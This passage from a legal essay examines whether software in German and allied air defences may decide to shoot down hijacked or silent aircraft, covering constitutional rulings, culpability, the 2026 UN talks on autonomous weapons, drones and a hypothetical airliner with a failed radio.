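Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, told the Human Rights Council in 2013 that machines lack morality and mortality and so should not hold power over life and death. A year earlier, the American philosopher Peter Asaro had argued that a killing is arbitrary unless someone who understands the value of a life has weighed the reasons for taking it. If they are right, a machine's decision to fire wrongs the people it kills even where a human could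 lawfully have fired. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued on related grounds for banning autonomous weapons aimed at people, most recently in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher replied in 2016 that critics of autonomous weapons were stretching the idea of dignity too far. He argued that it makes no difference to someone under attack whether a pilot or a program released the bomb. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist and herself a critic of such weapons, came to a similar view in 2019. She doubted that they offend dignity more clearly than other ways of killing people do. Artillery crews, for example, rarely deliberate about the individuals their shells will hit. She advised opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

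The dispute over machine decisions makes little difference to the passengers of a renegade aircraft. The judges found that the state treats them as mere objects even when a minister with a conscience gives the order. Leaving the decision to software would not improve that treatment, but it is hard to show that it would make it worse.

The argument matters more when only attackers are on board. The judges thought that shooting down an attacker respects him, because the state is holding him responsible for what he freely chose to do. Holding someone responsible is something people do to one another. Software that fires at a radar track makes no judgement about the attacker, and it would fire at a falling satellite by the same criteria.

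By the Constitutional Court's reasoning, a person should examine the attacker's conduct before the missile is fired, even if that person does not press the button. Parliament arguably judged that conduct in advance when it passed the rule, just as it sets the penalty for a crime in advance. But a criminal court imposes the penalty only after examining what the particular defendant did.

### Whether software decides or only carries out a decision

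When a danger affects more than one Land, the Federal Constitutional Court does not let the cabinet delegate its decision to the defence minister, even in an emergency. The court is much less likely to allow delegation to a program, which holds no office and which parliament cannot question or vote out.

Defenders of automation argue that the ministers make the decision when they approve the firing rule, so the cabinet delegates nothing. The software merely carries out that decision, as a guidance system steers a missile after launch. Governments have had the same disagreement in the UN talks on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked them whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the system selects its target. Turkey accepts something like this. In a United Nations transcript, its delegate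 says that nobody should read the text as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

The strength of the defence depends on what the vote leaves undecided. Suppose the cabinet establishes that a particular aircraft has only attackers on board and votes to destroy it if it crosses a certain line before Frankfurt. Software that tracks the aircraft and fires when it crosses the line only has to measure its position, because the ministers have already decided who will die and why.

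Suppose the cabinet votes in January that a battery may engage any aircraft that meets five conditions, one of which is that the person flying it intends to crash it into people. When the software applies those conditions to an aircraft in June, it makes most of the decision to engage, because it has to determine that person's intent.

German administrative law draws a similar line for much less serious decisions. Since 2017, an authority may issue an administrative decision entirely by machine only if legislation allows it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. A routine fee notice can meet both conditions. The rule does not apply directly to a missile launch, which is not technically an administrative decision. But a shootdown order depends almost entirely on judgement, so it would be odd to require a human for a contested building permit and not for a shootdown.

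The position is less clear when the danger stays within one Land, because the defence ministry may then delegate the decision internally. But it is meant to delegate along the military chain of command, which ends with a soldier.

### Nobody to excuse

A pilot who shoots down an occupied airliner may hope to be excused because she had to choose within minutes between two terrible outcomes. The person who writes a firing rule has time to think and consult colleagues, so she is not acting in an emergency, even if software later applies the rule in one. The software can't be excused either, because it has no guilt.

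In 2017 the German ethics commission on automated driving noted that a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. Courts judge this afterwards from the particular circumstances, and the commission thought that nobody could readily turn such verdicts into general instructions written beforehand. A programmer who tries to write such instructions is treating an act that the law may excuse as one that it permits.

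People who set up a weapon can be held responsible for the deaths it causes even if they were far away. In 1994 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held three members of East Germany's National Defence Council responsible as perpetrators for deaths at the inner-German border. Mines had killed some of the victims, and none of the three men had been nearby. But they had known what the border system was for, while someone who writes a firing rule may sincerely believe that no airliner will ever meet its conditions. German courts treat a death as intentional if the defendant foresaw it as possible and accepted it. If she trusted that it would not happen, they can convict her only of negligence.

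This argument is weaker when a person switches the battery to automatic during an attack. An officer who does so with a hijacked airliner four minutes away is in much the same position as the pilot, and she may deserve the same excuse. The excuse would apply only to her and to that decision, so a ministry that left the battery in automatic mode for a year could not rely on it.

Leaving the decision to software would also remove a practical safeguard, because a pilot who fears a trial will look for an alternative before shooting. The software's logs might give a court better evidence than a pilot's memory of such a stressful event, but the court would see them only after the aircraft had been shot down.

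### Speed and accuracy

Pilots and cabin crew told the court in 2005 that ministers would have to decide too fast and with too little information. The argument for machines starts from this problem, because a system that combines radar, flight plans and transponder codes within seconds might decide better. The Patriot losses of 2003 show that it might also decide worse, but software is more likely than ministers to improve.

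A less obvious advantage of speed is that it leaves more time before the decision to shoot. Suppose it takes three minutes for an order to travel from ministers to a fighter pilot who then fires. An airliner at 800 km/h covers 40 km in that time, so the ministers must decide while it is at least 40 km from the last point where a shot is useful. With a battery that needs 15 seconds, the decision can wait until the airliner is about 3 km from that point. The extra minutes might let the passengers break into the cockpit, or let a confused pilot find the right frequency. For anyone who accepts shootdowns in principle, this is a serious reason to want automation.

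Waiting means that wreckage that would have fallen on fields falls on suburbs instead. Even with the extra minutes, the software could not determine what the person at the controls intends.

The argument also falls short in Germany, because better software addresses the practical objections to the 2005 procedure but not the objection about dignity.

None of this is an argument against software that stops people from firing. For example, the software could block a missile battery from launching at any track with an airliner's flight plan unless two officers override it. Such a lock might have saved the Iranian airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down in 1988. It could also delay a justified shot in a state that allows shootdowns, but not in Germany, where no shot at an occupied aircraft is lawful.

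### The rules on autonomous weapons in late 2026

Weapons law has developed mostly for war, and little of it applies to a peacetime hijacking. The main American rule is the January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before the Pentagon develops or fields them. The directive exempts from this review some supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, provided they select only materiel as targets, a category that includes an airliner with people aboard.

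The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. On 4 September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts agreed by consensus on elements for a future instrument. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technical components that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

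Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it seems to cover a battery with an automatic mode even when the crew has switched that mode off. It would also cover a system that gives the crew only a veto, since the missile launches without anyone intervening. Some governments may resist that reading. *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, from the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands in Geneva, lists whether to include existing defensive systems among the points that divided delegations.

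The lawyer Aurel Sari raises a further difficulty in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts referred to components "functionally integrated" with the weapon, while the final text requires only that they operate together. In a network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and a third machine may fire, and the combination can change from one engagement to the next. The same difficulty would apply to German air defence, which also uses civil radars. If those radars supply data to an automatic battery, they might count as parts of a weapon.

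The draft that the experts discussed over the summer contained detailed guidance on human judgement and control. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged governments to keep this guidance and proposed two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. The other would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles, as earlier drafts had done.

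Only the second addition would help a hijacked airliner. A battery's target profile represents an aircraft, so a ban on targeting people would not apply, however many were aboard. The second addition would help because an airliner is not military by nature, whatever hijackers do with it. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and is back in ordinary use by the time the weapon strikes. An airliner whose passengers have just overpowered the hijackers would be in the same position.

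Governments did not take up this advice. In September, when they discussed the adopted report, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and Panama regretted the absence of guidance on how to apply human judgement in practice. The transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also shows that the major powers read the result differently. Russia accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to choose what form that control takes. The United States praised the passages on control and human judgement as critical advances. France listed what was still missing, including limits on how far a system may change the parameters of its own mission.

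At first a treaty seemed within reach. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject, and the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the negotiations proposed completing a draft protocol by 2028, as Løvold reported in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. It works by consensus, so any state can block an agreement.

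Magnus Løvold, who favours a treaty, describes the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). At about two in the morning, the text still contained a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone.

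The experts now have until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and states will decide only then whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called this a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one.

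Germany and France have for some years promoted a two-tier approach, which would prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of armed conflict and regulate the rest. Germany was not among the seven states that led the push for a binding protocol. Before the conference, it submitted a joint paper with Belgium, France and Singapore that mentioned the convention's procedure for adding protocols as one option.

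A binding protocol would still have left renegade aircraft largely to national law. The convention applies to armed conflict, and the draft definition in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) began with a bracketed phrase that limited it to the convention's scope. The ICRC warns that states might use autonomous weapons against people in ordinary law enforcement, and thinks this would probably violate human rights law, which allows force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. For a German battery in peacetime, the 2006 ruling is already stricter than any proposal under discussion in Geneva.

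### Aircraft without passengers

The arguments do not all carry over to aircraft without passengers. The table applies them under German law.

| Argument | Occupied aircraft | Attackers-only aircraft | Unoccupied aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firing rule is a forbidden authorisation | Applies | Parliament could authorise it but has not | Section 15a authorises shots at unmanned aircraft |
| Killing by machine is a further wrong | Adds little | Has most force here | Does not apply |
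| The cabinet must decide | Even the cabinet may not order it | Applies if more than one Land is in danger | The same |
| Nobody is excused | Applies | Matters if the shot was a mistake | Matters if somebody was on board after all |
| Machines are faster and better | Cannot make the shot lawful | Helps little with finding out who is on board | Helps most |

For an aircraft with only attackers on board, the judges assume that a fighter crew can warn the pilot and see how he reacts. A missile battery cannot look into the cockpit or give visual signals, as a fighter does by rocking its wings. It could send a radio call and wait for an answer, but radio is the channel that most often fails. A machine decision to shoot down such an aircraft would therefore first require a visible warning, software that recognises a change of course as an answer, and some way of establishing that no passengers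 are on board. By then a person has probably seen the aircraft, and there is little reason to leave the decision to fire to software.

Automating the decision to shoot makes sense when the targets are drones. They may arrive by the dozen, and the main question is whether they are too small to hold a person. Software can measure size far better than it can infer intentions. Radar alone is not enough, because the strength of an echo is a poor guide to size. A paraglider carries a person but returns a weak echo because it is mostly fabric and string. A camera should confirm the size before the battery fires.

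The wording of section 15a(2) does not settle whether a soldier must approve each shot. If parliament wants to allow automatic fire, it should say so and limit such fire to objects too small to carry a person.

### States that allow shootdowns

The arguments from the German constitution do not apply in states that allow the shootdown of an occupied aircraft. Russia's law of 2006 already resembles a firing rule, because it requires the armed forces to destroy an aircraft once certain conditions are met. But conditions such as "reliable information" and "real danger" require judgement, and a programmer would have to replace them with quantities a computer can measure, such as distance and minutes of radio silence. The resulting rule would be broader or narrower than the statute, in ways parliament had not voted on.

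France and Britain are also bound by the European Convention on Human Rights. In the Gibraltar case of 1995, the Strasbourg judges did not blame the soldiers who fired, because they honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to. The judges did condemn how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. Software cannot hold an honest belief, so after a machine decision a court could look only at the planning, including who chose the machine's setting and what they knew about its errors.

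### A silent airliner over the capital

Suppose a missile battery guards a capital. After weeks of drone alarms, someone has set it to fire on any aircraft that enters a zone 40 km in radius and does not answer two radio calls within a minute. An airliner carrying 180 people is inside the zone, heading for the city's airport, when its radio fails.

The pilots follow international procedure. They set the transponder to 7600, the code for a failed radio, and because they are flying in cloud, they continue on their planned route to land at their destination. That route takes them straight towards the battery. When they cross the edge of the zone at 480 km/h, they are five minutes from its centre. One minute later, 32 km from the centre, they have not answered, and the aircraft meets the condition.

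If the software only advises, an officer who sees a silent track can ask a civil controller about it. The controller tells her that the airliner went quiet twenty minutes ago but has stayed on its route, so she holds fire and it lands. If the software fires unless she vetoes it within 30 seconds, she may still be on the telephone to the controller when the missile launches, and if the software decides alone, nobody consults the controller.

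The battery's automatic setting would be unlawful in Germany even before any aircraft arrived. It covers occupied airliners, which no statute allows or could allow, and no cabinet has considered the particular aircraft. Whoever chose the setting could not plead a sudden emergency, and could not easily plead surprise. German fighters check one or two airliners a month that are out of radio contact. If only one in twenty of these entered the zone, the battery would shoot down about one innocent airliner a year.

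States that permit shootdowns ought to reject the setting as well. Killing 180 people because of a broken radio is not "absolutely necessary" under the European Convention, and the states that adopted Article 3 bis of the Chicago Convention promised not to do it. Even the doctrine of double effect, which is more permissive than the German ruling, justifies a shootdown only when there is a real attack.

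Software that read the 7600 code, checked the flight plan and fired only if the airliner left the approach path would save this aircraft. But a hijacker who knew the rule would also set 7600 and follow the flight plan, and in some capitals the approach path runs very close to the likely targets. Washington's Reagan airport is about 5 km from the White House, less than a minute's flight. To stop a hijacker there, the battery would have to fire within seconds of a turn, and an honest crew might make the same turn to avoid a flock of birds.

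The remaining way to make automatic fire safe for airliners is to keep them out of the zone. Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights on the first day of the Russian invasion in February 2022, and its air defences have not had to tell airliners from missiles since. Russia kept Grozny's airport open during drone attacks until its missiles hit the Azerbaijani Embraer. But clearing airspace takes time. On 11 September 2001 American controllers needed about two and a half hours to land some 4,500 aircraft, and any whose radio had failed would have met this battery's condition for firing.
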